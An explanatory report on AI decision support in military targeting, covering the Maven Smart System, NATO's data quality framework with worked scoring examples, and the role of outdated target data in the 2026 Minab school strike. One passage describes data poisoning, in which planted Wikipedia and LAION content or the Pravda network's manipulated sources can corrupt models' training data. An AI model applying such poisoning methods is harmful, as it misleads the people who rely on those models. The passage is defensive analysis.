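# Trust, data quality and human control in AI-supported military decision-making

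## What is AI decision support, and how do armed forces use it?

An AI decision support system is software that uses AI to give analysis, predictions or recommendations to a person who then decides. Armed forces use such systems to search drone video, sort intelligence, propose targets, match weapons to those targets and draft plans. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir makes to combine battlefield data and plan strikes. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. In the US air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, American forces used Maven to help strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, about 340 a day.

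A decision support system advises people, whereas an autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Diplomats and lawyers have focused mostly on autonomous weapons. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) argue in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that this focus has overshadowed other military uses of AI that may turn out to matter more.

The line between the two is clear on paper, but in practice it depends on what the person does between the recommendation and the strike. An officer who approves whatever appears on the screen is still formally using decision support, though the software has in effect made the choice. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, centres on a subtler worry, that the software shapes the decision before the person gets to it. For example, a commander who picks from a list of ten targets is choosing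 only among those the software selected.

Armed forces have used computers to inform decisions for decades, in air defence for example, and most of that software follows fixed rules. A program that works out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed applies a formula, so the same inputs always give the same answer and anyone can check it. AI in the present sense learns statistical patterns from large amounts of data, which lets it handle tasks that nobody can write rules for, such as recognising a half-hidden vehicle. But even its makers often cannot trace how an input led to an output. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that the word "support" assumes the software helps, when it may sometimes weaken the judgement of the person using it.

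### One sighting, from sensor to strike

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its troops, starting with drone video that it had too few analysts to watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. The Maven Smart System grew out of that project. It now serves every US combatant command, and NATO has its own version. In October 2026, the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

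*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, is the fullest public account of how the system works. It draws on public demonstrations, press reports and unpublished Palantir documents. Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI* adds a transcript of a demonstration that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave at a Palantir conference in March 2026. Both accounts rely heavily on people with a stake in the product, so they describe the system when it works well.

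Suppose, as an invented case, that a drone films three trucks beside a warehouse. The video enters Maven as one feed among many. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was drawing on 179 data sources in 2024, and CSIS's industry contacts put the present figure significantly higher. Drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents arrive in formats that their makers never meant to work together, and ordinary software has to translate them. This is dull work, and much of the gain may lie in it. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that his people used to spend 97 per cent of their time getting data together and 3 per cent analysing it. (He was making a point, presumably, and had not timed anyone.)

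In the next step, fusion, the software places everything it holds about the area on one map, and the user switches layers on and off. Stanley said that this replaced eight or nine separate systems. Fusion, too, is mostly ordinary software. It combines the data on the trucks with whatever the military already believes about the warehouse. The site may have an entry in a target database, which is the official record of sites that forces may attack, with the intelligence held on each. Intelligence staff also keep "no-strike" lists of places such as schools. The software restricts data by clearance, so what users see depends on their rank and role, and two people looking at the same warehouse may see different facts.

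Computer vision, the branch of AI that picks out objects in images, can find the trucks. A model trained on many example pictures draws a yellow box around each vehicle and labels it, and an analyst then confirms or rejects the label. The military is eager to use these models because it collects far more imagery than people can look at. In 2022, the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's pictures.

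The models' accuracy varies with conditions such as the weather. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how one US Army corps developed Maven, describes soldiers who noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy drop. That is a healthy sign, but users can only notice a drop if they have some other way of knowing what is on the ground.

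A detection becomes a possible target when someone nominates it. In Stanley's demonstration, nominating an item took three clicks and moved it to a "target board" whose columns represent stages of decision. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the system can also produce target lists by type (radar stations, missile batteries, senior commanders) and rank them by strategic importance.

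It is less clear which part of the software does that ranking. Klare links it to Claude, the language model that the AI company Anthropic supplied to Maven from late 2024. A language model is an AI system that is trained on vast amounts of text and can answer questions and write in ordinary language. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, however, reports that Claude recommended no targets directly and served as a sophisticated interface to the other modules. The article adds that Maven's data fusion and damage assessment are older than any language model. In CSIS's description, which falls somewhere between the two, Maven's users can use language models to question the data in plain words, analyse documents they upload and build small assistants. A former chief technology officer of the project said that the models could also take in thousands of computer-vision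 detections, find patterns in them over time, and help analysts to interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action. A tool that does all this influences which targets are ranked highest, even if its output is not called a recommendation.

The models behind these tools have since changed. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon moved Maven to other suppliers after a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use. According to the same report, the Pentagon's technology chief said that users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better and found Grok faster. What users had learned about when to trust the old model may not hold for the new one.

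In the warehouse example, someone has nominated the site and asks for ways to strike it. Maven proposes courses of action by comparing the aircraft and other weapons in the area on time to target, distance, fuel and munitions, and it lists the best match first. The demonstration presented this as AI, but public descriptions do not establish what method Maven uses, and ordinary scoring software could compare options on four or five known quantities. The user can change the criteria, which matters because a ranking weighted towards speed may put a larger bomb first than one weighted towards caution.

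The next stage is approval, and Pentagon policy requires people to select all targets. The full process involves many people. Defense One, drawing on the journalist Shashank Joshi, describes six steps. A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build the database of possible targets and the no-strike list. A "weaponeer" matches munitions to targets, and a lawyer tells the commander what each strike would entail. Planners turn the result into a war plan, and operations staff use it to write orders for the units that fly. Maven shortens several of these steps without eliminating them, so a lawyer who once had a day with a file may now have much less time. After the strike, sensors film the result, the damage assessment goes back into the system, and the lists change.

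### Twenty people and two thousand

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco reported in 2024 that the corps, using Maven with roughly 20 people, had matched the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell drew on more than 2,000 staff, and many regard it as the most efficient in US military history.

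This striking claim rests on thin evidence. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one exercise, but they reported no measurements to support the comparison, and they withheld details of the system because the military still uses it. CSIS repeats the passage word for word, so it adds no independent evidence. The exercises ended with live rounds fired at practice targets, which tests speed and coordination fairly well but is a poor way to check whether an old record about a building is still true. Probasco also does not say whether the 20 include the software company engineers who worked beside the soldiers.

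Other figures also suggest gains, but of very different sizes. CSIS credits Maven with a tenfold rise in the number of targets that US forces could strike in a day. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on American television in October 2026 that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Assuming a forty-hour week, this implies a saving of about a thousandfold. These figures plainly don't measure the same thing. It is plausible that AI saves a great deal of staff time, but no outsider has been able to check how much it saves or on which tasks.

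Carrying out 1,000 strikes in four hours would give the person who decides a little over 14 seconds for each, so any proper examination of the targets would have to happen elsewhere in the process. Probasco reports that army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, counting targets dismissed as well as targets chosen. If a cell of 20 people divided those decisions evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

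None of these figures measures accuracy. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but offers no data on errors. The limited evidence available is discouraging. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of Maven in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose after its introduction, with no sign that the AI had reduced it. This does not show that Maven caused the rise, since the number and kind of strikes may also have changed, but the campaign provides no support for the claim that AI makes targeting more precise.

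### Beyond targeting

Most military decisions concern matters other than whom to attack, and the same kinds of software support many of them. Nadibaidze and colleagues list uses in maintenance, logistics, personnel, early warning and the simulation of possible campaigns. Logistics seems to lag behind tactical uses. At a conference Harper covered, Stanley said the Pentagon was "really good" at tactical uses but not yet good at connecting its supply data all the way back to procurement, which it would need to do in a war lasting many months.

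Language models have spread fastest in office work such as summarising intelligence, searching documents and drafting text. Maven has a tool that helps staff work out which intelligence they may release to allies, a notoriously slow process. One American official told Vincent that the official's team must now run each piece of work through AI at least once before submitting it.

Ukraine has gone furthest in building such tools during a war of national survival. Its Delta system puts reports from drones, satellites and troops on a digital map shared by frontline units and their headquarters. In *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare* (Hunder, 2026), Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, describes the ministry's goal as one operating system that would recommend decisions to human commanders at every level, from frontline units to strategic command,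 along a front of 1,200 kilometres.

### Data, trust, control and accountability

Whether any of this advice deserves a place in a decision about life and death depends on four things.

Data quality is how fit data are for a given use, judged by measurable attributes such as accuracy, completeness and timeliness. A five-year-old photograph may be good enough for locating a bridge but useless for telling who lives in the house beside it. To judge fitness, a user needs the data's provenance and lineage, the record of where they came from and how people and programs have since moved and changed them. An out-of-date record appears to have contributed to the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the 2026 war.

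Trust is useful only when it matches how reliable a system is at the task in hand, which is called calibrated trust. People can trust a system too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants, while algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. The same person can move from aversion to bias. GZERO Media (2026) relates a story from the journalist Katrina Manson about an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic, came to trust the machine, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why it had flagged each target.

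Human control has a weak and a strong sense. In the weak sense, a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person approves it. A targeter who only clicks to approve meets that standard. The stronger sense, meaningful human control, also requires that people have the information, time and power to change the outcome. "Meaningful human control" has no agreed legal definition, which is one reason governments can all endorse something like it.

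Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and bear its consequences. Armies have long assigned it through the chain of command. Decision support also involves people and organizations outside that chain, such as the office that maintains a database and the company that trained a model.

The invented warehouse shows how the four depend on each other. The target database lists it as an ammunition store because an informant said so six years ago. Two years later a food wholesaler moved in, but nobody changed the entry. The computer-vision model now correctly detects three trucks outside, with 94 per cent confidence. Trucks at an ammunition store suggest that someone is moving ammunition, so the software ranks the site near the top of its list. It also estimates that a strike would kill no civilians, because the same entry implies that no civilians work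 there.

The analyst sees "94%" next to the recommendation and takes it as confidence in the whole recommendation, but it applies only to the trucks. Forty recommendations this week have looked fine, though no one has visited any of the sites, and the analyst accepts this one too. The approving officer has ninety seconds to decide. The screen shows the aircraft, the flight time and the estimate of zero civilian deaths, but the date of the informant's report is several clicks away. The officer can refuse but sees no reason to. Showing that date beside the percentage might have been enough to stop the strike.

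Afterwards the officer can point to the analyst, and the analyst to the database. The office that keeps the database never knew that anyone would rely on that entry, and the supplier can show that its software ranked the site correctly on the data it had. If no particular person is responsible for the entry, nobody in particular has to check the informant's other reports, and the sites in those reports stay on the list. Analysts who hear about the wholesaler may also stop trusting the software altogether, even when it correctly warns them that a building on the list is full of people.

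## How does NATO define and check the quality of data?

The *Data Quality Framework for the Alliance* sets out a common method for describing and checking data (NATO, 2025). NATO approved the public version on 6 August 2025. The framework covers national, commercial and open-source data as well as the data that NATO's own bodies produce. It grew out of NATO's *Data Exploitation Framework Strategic Plan*, which defence ministers endorsed in October 2022, and one of its purposes is to supply data good enough to train and run AI tools.

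The framework divides quality into seven dimensions, which people can measure and improve one at a time. The examples below are invented.

| Dimension | What it measures | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How well values represent the real thing they describe | The coordinates of an ammunition store fall on the house next door. |
| Completeness | Whether all the data that a particular use requires are present | The record of a command post omits the clinic on its ground floor. |
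| Consistency | Whether values for the same thing agree, within a dataset and between datasets | The army's map shows a bridge as open, while the air force's shows it as destroyed. |
| Uniqueness | Whether the data are free of duplicates, including copies that no longer match | Two units log the same missile launcher, and headquarters counts two. |
| Timeliness | How current the data are, and how long they take to arrive | A convoy's position appears on the map forty minutes after a drone films it. |
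| Validity | Whether the data follow set formats and rules | A grid reference has a digit missing. |
| Granularity | How much detail remains after rounding or grouping | A report gives a rocket launcher's position to the nearest kilometre. |

A computer can do much of this checking. Accuracy is harder to check because someone has to compare the record with the world. A grid reference with the right number of digits is valid even if it points to the wrong building. An organisation in a hurry will probably measure what is easy to measure, so its scores may overstate the quality of its data.

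Even easy checks can let ambiguous data through. *The JAPCC AI Handbook* (Chochtoulas, Nayyar and colleagues, 2026), a guide for officers published by a NATO-linked air power centre that does not make NATO policy, lists 111293, 11.12.1993 and 12/11/1993 as three ways of writing one date, and says a person would easily see that they match. An American might, but a British officer would read the last as 12 November, and a validity check could pass it under either reading.

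NATO's definition of completeness includes rules about which gaps are acceptable, since an empty field may mean either "none" or "nobody looked". The handbook describes two common remedies: deleting incomplete entries or filling the gaps with a substitute such as the average. Either may be adequate for aircraft fuel records, but in a field for the number of civilians at a site, an average from other sites would be a guess that looks like an observation.

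### Indicators, metadata and lineage

NATO uses indicators to measure a dimension. An indicator compares how the data look, which NATO calls profiling, with how they should look, which it calls validation. Suppose a headquarters holds 1,000 site records and requires each to have been checked within the past year. Profiling shows that 880 records give the date of the last check, and 610 of those dates fall within the past year. The date field therefore scores 0.88 for completeness, and the records score 0.61 for timeliness. If the headquarters shortens the limit to six months, the timeliness score is likely to fall even though the data have not changed.

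NATO adds that quality indicators must suit the type of data and its use. For example, counting missing digits is a sensible way to check a table of coordinates, but it can't detect blur in a photograph.

The results should then accompany the data as metadata, or data about data. NATO's existing standards already require whoever posts data to a shared space to describe them so that others can find them, and to add security labels that control who may open them. The framework adds quality metadata, such as a score or a written assessment for each dimension, so that decision-makers can take the data's quality into account. The quality metadata also need updating, because a timeliness score of 1.0 that has not been revised since 2023 no longer shows that the data are current.

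Quality metadata also include provenance and lineage. A drone video may be compressed, cropped, automatically labelled and fused with an intercepted phone call before anyone sees the result, and each step can add an error or remove a caveat. Provenance also helps analysts avoid the old intelligence problem of mistaking one source for several. Three agencies may each list a building as a weapons store, which looks like strong confirmation even if all three entries come from the same informant.

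### A record that scores 0.87

Take an invented record of a building that an army lists as a militia headquarters. The coordinates are right to the metre, every field has an entry, no other database contradicts it, and there is only one copy. The formats are correct and the detail is ample. But nobody has checked the site for 60 months, and the targeting staff want a check within the past six. They score timeliness as the permitted age divided by the actual age, so it comes to 6/60, or 0.1. The other six dimensions score 1.0, and the average is

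(6 × 1.0 + 0.1) / 7 = 6.1 / 7 ≈ 0.87.

Nobody should attack the building on the strength of this record, despite its high average, because the militia may have left years ago. The average stays high because each dimension carries only a seventh of the weight, so even a timeliness score of zero would leave it at 0.86. Giving timeliness more weight is a weak remedy, because it would have to count for about 56 per cent of the total before the average fell to 0.5. A separate minimum for each dimension works better, since a record that fails on any one of them is then rejected. NATO calls for an assessment against each dimension, but its public text neither mentions an average nor sets a minimum.

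The accuracy score of 1.0 is also doubtful. Whoever gave it presumably found that the entry matched the report in the file, which is five years old. If a family has since moved in, the record is badly wrong, and rereading the file won't show it. A low timeliness score is therefore a reason to trust the accuracy score less.

Suppose that army engineers want the same record for a map of the district. They only need to know where the building stands, and they accept data up to ten years old. The permitted age is now twice the actual age, so timeliness gets the maximum score of 1.0 and the record passes on every measure, although nothing in it has changed. NATO distinguishes intrinsic quality, which is independent of any use, from extrinsic quality, which depends on what a decision requires. The age of 60 months is intrinsic, whereas the scores of 0.1 and 1.0 each apply to only one use. The UK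 government's *Government Data Quality Framework* is based on the same idea of fitness for purpose. Passing on the date of the last check is safer than passing on a score alone, because a targeting officer who receives the engineers' 1.0 may take it as clearance.

Under NATO's principle, staff must also communicate the quality of data to the people and programs that use them. In the earlier warehouse example, staff would have had to show the officer the date of the informant's report.

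A warning can be lost at many points before it reaches that officer. Fusion software may copy a site's location on to the map without its date, a language model may summarise the entry in a sentence that sounds certain, and a ranking program may count the site as confirmed. To prevent this, each program has to read the quality metadata and pass it on, and the last one has to show the warning where the officer is looking or block the nomination until someone rechecks the site. NATO's public text doesn't prescribe any of these designs.

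### Repairing the cause

NATO wants its members and its own bodies to manage data quality as a continuous cycle, adapted from a professional association of data managers. Staff measure data against a standard, look for the root cause of any failure, repair it if they can, and keep monitoring.

Control is the routine part of the cycle. A database might refuse any site record without a date, or flag a record once its last check is six months old. For assurance, reviewers choose the measures, apply them and judge the results. Improvement starts from the reason for a failure, which may have nothing to do with software. For example, the analyst who followed the militia headquarters may have moved to another post without being replaced. Giving the analyst's whole list to a successor would also help keep the forty other sites on it up to date, which correcting that one record would not.

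CIGI's *Bytes and Battles* (2024), a paper by two United Nations researchers, similarly distinguishes data cleaning, which removes errors, from data hygiene, which keeps data accurate and relevant afterwards. Hygiene is probably more important for a target database, since many of its entries were correct when written but may have since become outdated.

NATO also recommends automated alerts and anomaly detection software. A program can easily catch a stale record if the record is dated. Anomaly detection is less likely to catch it, because the record looks the same as it did when it was correct.

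### When a model learns from the data

Machine learning adds a second way for bad data to cause errors, beyond people or programs looking up faulty records. A model learns the faults in its training data and applies them to new cases. The framework includes considerations for machine learning, but they are only mentioned in the public text. Much of the practical detail comes from other NATO documents and from the handbook by Chochtoulas and colleagues.

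Many models first need training data in which people have labelled what each example shows. The model learns from these labels as if they were correct. In the handbook's example, a model meant to predict incursions into NATO airspace can learn to identify them only if its training data include labelled incursions, real or simulated. Labelling is slow and takes many people. A US intelligence and surveillance wing once sought volunteers to label satellite images, and airmen from many backgrounds helped. If such volunteers label fuel tankers as missile carriers, the model will learn the mistake, and checking the sharpness or date of the images will not reveal it.

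NATO's data architecture calls for label categories that fit common standards, so that "armoured vehicle" means the same in one country's data as in another's. ISO/IEC's civilian standard *Artificial intelligence* (2024) sets out a process that armed forces could use to label training data.

Rare events are a separate problem because they can make overall accuracy misleading. The handbook gives the example of a stream of emails of which 0.01 per cent are malicious. A model that labels every email safe is right 99.99 per cent of the time but misses every malicious one. Developers can give more weight to the rare cases, remove some of the common ones or create artificial examples, though the handbook recommends original data where possible. Anyone buying a system to find something rare should ask how many of the real cases it found.

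Training data can also come from a setting too different from the one where the model is used. The handbook gives the example of a model trained on air traffic at Chicago's O'Hare airport in the 1990s and then used at Bagram airfield in Afghanistan in 2010. In practice, many military models are trained on peacetime or test-range data because the most relevant records are often classified or subject to national restrictions. A tool trained mainly on wars between states may overlook irregular fighters. A tool that recommends how to defend a base may favour the places where soldiers used to report incidents, regardless of the present threat.

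Each record in such a collection could score 1.0 on accuracy, validity and the other measures, because the problem is which records the collection contains. Completeness comes closest to covering this, as it requires all the data needed for a particular use, but someone has to know what is missing to check it.

A model that performs well at first can also get worse. In data drift, the inputs change. The handbook describes a model that recognises fourth-generation fighters and then meets more and more fifth-generation ones, which were scarce in its training data. In concept drift, the underlying patterns change, as might happen when a sixth generation enters service. The handbook suggests that commanders require immediate notice when performance falls below a set threshold. They can then accept the risk, have the model retrained or switch to something else. This is one of the handbook's most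 useful ideas because it links a measurement to a person who has to act on it. But it only works if someone keeps checking the model's answers against what is really there, which may be impossible for much of the territory in a war.

Unlike drift, data poisoning is deliberate. Someone corrupts data to weaken a model or steer its answers. INSS (2026), an Israeli research institute, describes how small changes to Wikipedia and to LAION, a large public collection of captioned images, can end up in the training data of language and vision models. It also describes the Pravda network, a Russian-linked operation that places manipulated content in open sources, including several language editions of Wikipedia. Developers may later collect that text for training, or a language model may retrieve it while answering a question. Armed forces that buy general-purpose language models take on this risk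 even if they protect their own databases.

Most of the seven dimensions do little to help detect planted articles. A planted article can be recent, complete, unique and correctly formatted, and if the attacker plants several, they will be consistent with each other. Provenance is a better defence, if the developer kept a record of it.

CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework* summarises official guidance from 2025, in which the agencies suggest distinguishing data drift from poisoning by drift's gradual onset. This is only a reasonable first guess, because an attacker can add false data slowly, and drift can happen overnight if an enemy repaints its trucks.

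### Who has to comply, and who checks

NATO's public text sets no numerical threshold that a record must meet, and with good reason. A six-month limit on a record's age would be far too loose for an air-defence battery that moves every night and needlessly strict for a bridge. But NATO draws on ISO 8000, an international standard that, according to *Towards a Data Quality Framework for EOSC*, defines data quality as the degree to which data fulfil requirements, so quality cannot be measured until someone writes those requirements down. Targeting staffs may well have such limits in classified rules, which outsiders cannot assess.

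The framework describes itself as guidance. The material that accompanies NATO's *Data Centric Reference Architecture for the Alliance* (2025), a technical blueprint, uses stricter language. It says that members and NATO's own bodies "must integrate" data quality principles to implement the framework. This describes what implementation involves but does not order members to implement the framework. The blueprint also leaves data governance decentralised, out of respect for national sovereignty.

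The *Data Strategy for the Alliance*, which NATO approved in February 2025, sets 2030 as the deadline for members and NATO bodies to be sharing and using "curated, quality data". One of its seven principles is that data should be "trusted", meaning that users and systems can assess the data's integrity for themselves. The strategy also calls for clearly defined ownership of data, which could matter more than any score because an entry with a named owner has someone to recheck it.

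Under the same strategy, the Digital Policy Committee, on which NATO's members sit, directs the work. A council of national chief data officers oversees how members carry out the policy, and the office of NATO's chief information officer is responsible within NATO's own bodies. NATO only encourages each member to set up a national data board. The published strategy gives none of these groups an explicit power to check the entries in a member's target database.

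NATO's *Alliance Digital Strategy* of 2026 comes closest to imposing an obligation on data quality. Its principles include standardised data labelling and metadata tagging, although the labelling is listed alongside access controls and so probably concerns who may see data more than what a training image shows. NATO's own bodies "shall strive" to meet the strategy's aims. Members are advised and strongly encouraged to follow it, and it becomes mandatory for them when they join a shared network for a NATO-led operation or for high-level consultation. The strategy's stated purpose is to make forces and systems work together from the outset, but compatible systems can still exchange outdated data.

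Enforcement is the weak point in NATO's approach to data quality. CSIS's *Calibrating NATO’s Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support*, written around 2024, warned that commanders could base decisions on old or irrelevant data and noted that NATO had no mechanism for enforcing AI standards. CEPA, another think tank, finds that members agree that standards are important but apply them differently. The 2026 strategy refers to a compliance mechanism but does not explain how it works. It also lists some of the indicators by which NATO will judge progress, including the share of missions that use cloud services, the gains that NATO attributes to AI, and the number of staff with digital qualifications. NATO plans to add more indicators, but none of those published measures how accurate or old the data are.

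## How did out-of-date data contribute to the strike on a school in Minab?

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had provisionally found the United States responsible, and that outdated targeting data may have caused the mistake. American records still described the school as part of a naval base.

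Government bodies have confirmed very little about the cause. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of the account comes from leaks by unnamed people who know the inquiry or the targeting process. They may be well informed, but they may also be protecting their own offices. The most reliable facts are those that reporters established from satellite pictures, video and web pages, because anyone can repeat that work.

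### From naval base to school

Satellite pictures from 2013 show the school in the same compound as a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, as Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore report in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. In December 2025, dozens of people were in the courtyard, apparently playing.

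*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg later found a 2018 picture showing brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that the school also had a public website and had been active online for years.

It is less clear when the building became a school. According to some accounts, Iran converted a military building; according to others, the school was built on the base's land. If children were already being taught there in 2013, the American entry may have been wrong from the start, and a rule about the age of records would address only part of the problem.

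### A note that never reached the target database

In 2019, an American intelligence analyst studying possible future targets noticed that the site had changed and now held a school. This information was leaked by sources who spoke to Katrina Manson of Bloomberg, whose article appears in Russian as ИноСМИ's *Обо всем знали* (2026). The analyst recorded the change in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. The New York Times had earlier reported that the analyst told one other person that the building looked like a school, and the two accounts may both be true.

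Staff reviewed the site several times in the following years but did not change the entry, according to the same leak. A letter to the defence secretary, which Senator Kaine's office has put online, complains that the military kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target.

The reviewers may have been looking at old imagery. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a report that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to 2019, a year after the picture with the football pitch. If that figure is right, even the old imagery probably showed a school, and newer pictures alone might not have helped. A reviewer who only wants to confirm that a known naval site still exists can check that the buildings are standing and overlook the significance of a playground.

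The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies intelligence to the US armed forces, runs the official database, MIDB. It dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual data entry. A more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In 2020, Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies. At least two of the tools in which analysts record what they see in images have never been connected to the official database, so other notes may also have failed to reach it.

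Updating these records takes a lot of work. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, American intelligence staff began updating the records of several thousand old targets there, and the most important information alone took them more than a year. In the mid-2010s, some entries for Syria, then a low priority, were 10 to 20 years out of date.

### The alerts that commanders reportedly bypassed

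Two people who had heard the investigation's preliminary findings told Cohen and his colleagues at CNN that US Central Command used outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) to create the coordinates for the strike.

In July 2026, three sources told CNN that senior officers had bypassed repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the alerts were part of the software that staff use to develop targets. The Chinese state news agency's summary, *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), adds that both MIDB and MARS clearly showed that staff had to update the information on Iranian targets before using it. In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reports that two of CNN's sources said commanders went ahead for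 "expediency".

The sources also linked that choice to pressure from Pentagon leaders, who shortly before the war and for weeks after it began pushed junior officers to supply targets quickly. Analysts could not update every entry, so they began with missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that most threatened American forces. Many lower-priority entries were still out of date when the bombing started, some by ten years.

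Updating the launcher entries first was reasonable, since a launcher can move overnight and kill Americans the next day. But this order prioritized targets by their danger to American forces, while an old entry for a fixed building mainly endangers whoever has since moved in. Commanders could have left buildings whose entries had not been updated off the opening day's target list. The only explanation in public accounts for why they did not is the word "expediency".

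The leaks are not fully consistent. If staff had reviewed the Minab site several times since 2019, its entry should not have been badly overdue for a check, unless those reviews did not count as updates. It is also unclear whether an alert appeared on the Minab entry itself or only on the Iranian list as a whole. A commander who saw only a general warning would have known that some entries were out of date, but not which one covered a site with a school.

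American targeting doctrine also includes an optional check called target vetting, in which staff test whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Central Command reviewed its targets before the campaign, but The Decoder reports that it is not publicly known whether the command requested vetting. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

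### The strike and the dead

The missiles seem to have hit their intended target. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that the weapons were highly accurate and guided, and that no malfunction sent them off course. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) cites several people familiar with the strike who said the school building itself was on the list. Bloomberg counts two missiles on the school and its grounds, while Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes three hitting the compound in rapid succession, with between 170 and 264 pupils present.

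The death tolls also differ, partly because they count different things:

- Airwars (2026), which monitors civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded at the school and a neighbouring pharmacy. A United Nations mission also gives 157 deaths.
- Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel (2026), in *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, give at least 165 civilians.
- The Iranian authorities gave a total of 168, according to Amnesty International (2026).
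- Iranian state media, as The Washington Post quoted them in March, put the toll at 175 or more.
- Iranian state media, as CNN quotes them, gave 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 people.

The number 168 appears once as the total death toll and once as the number of children killed, so somebody may have confused the two. Other counts of the children are lower. Iran's judiciary announced at least 110 dead schoolchildren but listed 66 boys and 54 girls, which adds up to 120. The authorities later published pictures of 119 children. Bloomberg reported at least 123 in September, and Iran's ambassador in Geneva said 150 students had died. Around 120 has the most support, though much of the information comes from the Iranian state, and an internet blackout made it harder to check.

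### An investigation without a published report

American staff normally assess a strike in three stages. The first two cover simple questions, such as whether the weapon hit its intended target. Cohen's sources said that staff finished both within a week and that the results indicated the United States was responsible. In the last stage, analysts, typically from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. As of early July, nobody had ordered this last stage. The sources called this unprecedented for a notable strike.

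A US official gave CNN a different explanation, saying that an independent investigation was meant to replace the last stage and that the two could not run at the same time. But one of CNN's sources said both could have gone ahead.

An Air Force general from outside Central Command led the investigation and delivered a report in April to the command, which kept it. The same US official said the command needed to look further because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. That is plausible, given the history of the database. But CNN's sources also said that only a handful of officers could see the findings from the interviews, so people planning further strikes on Iran could not learn from them.

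In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told staff the report would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). It had still not appeared in early December.

The official record is therefore limited. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. President Trump first suggested that Iran was to blame and claimed that it also had Tomahawk missiles, but munitions experts told CNN that it does not. By July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was "possible", but doubted that there could be a conclusive report. The United Nations mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

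### The dispute over AI

Early accounts mostly blamed people rather than the software. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* draws on former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. It blames those who gather intelligence and build target lists, saying they missed changes in satellite pictures and either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. The article argues that AI would be unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than people.

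Bloomberg's investigation of September 2026 attributes a larger role to AI. Its findings are also leaks, from officials involved in the unreleased inquiry. In Erfan's summary, the investigators named overreliance on AI as one cause, alongside old intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts. Erfan's headline has the Pentagon blaming AI, which is a stronger claim than the one in the article. With Maven, staff built and vetted lists of proposed targets in minutes instead of hours. Some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not.

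Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company may have left the military to check the data, while some military staff expected the software to do it. Who was wrong depends on what the contract said and what users were taught in training, which neither side appears to have disclosed.

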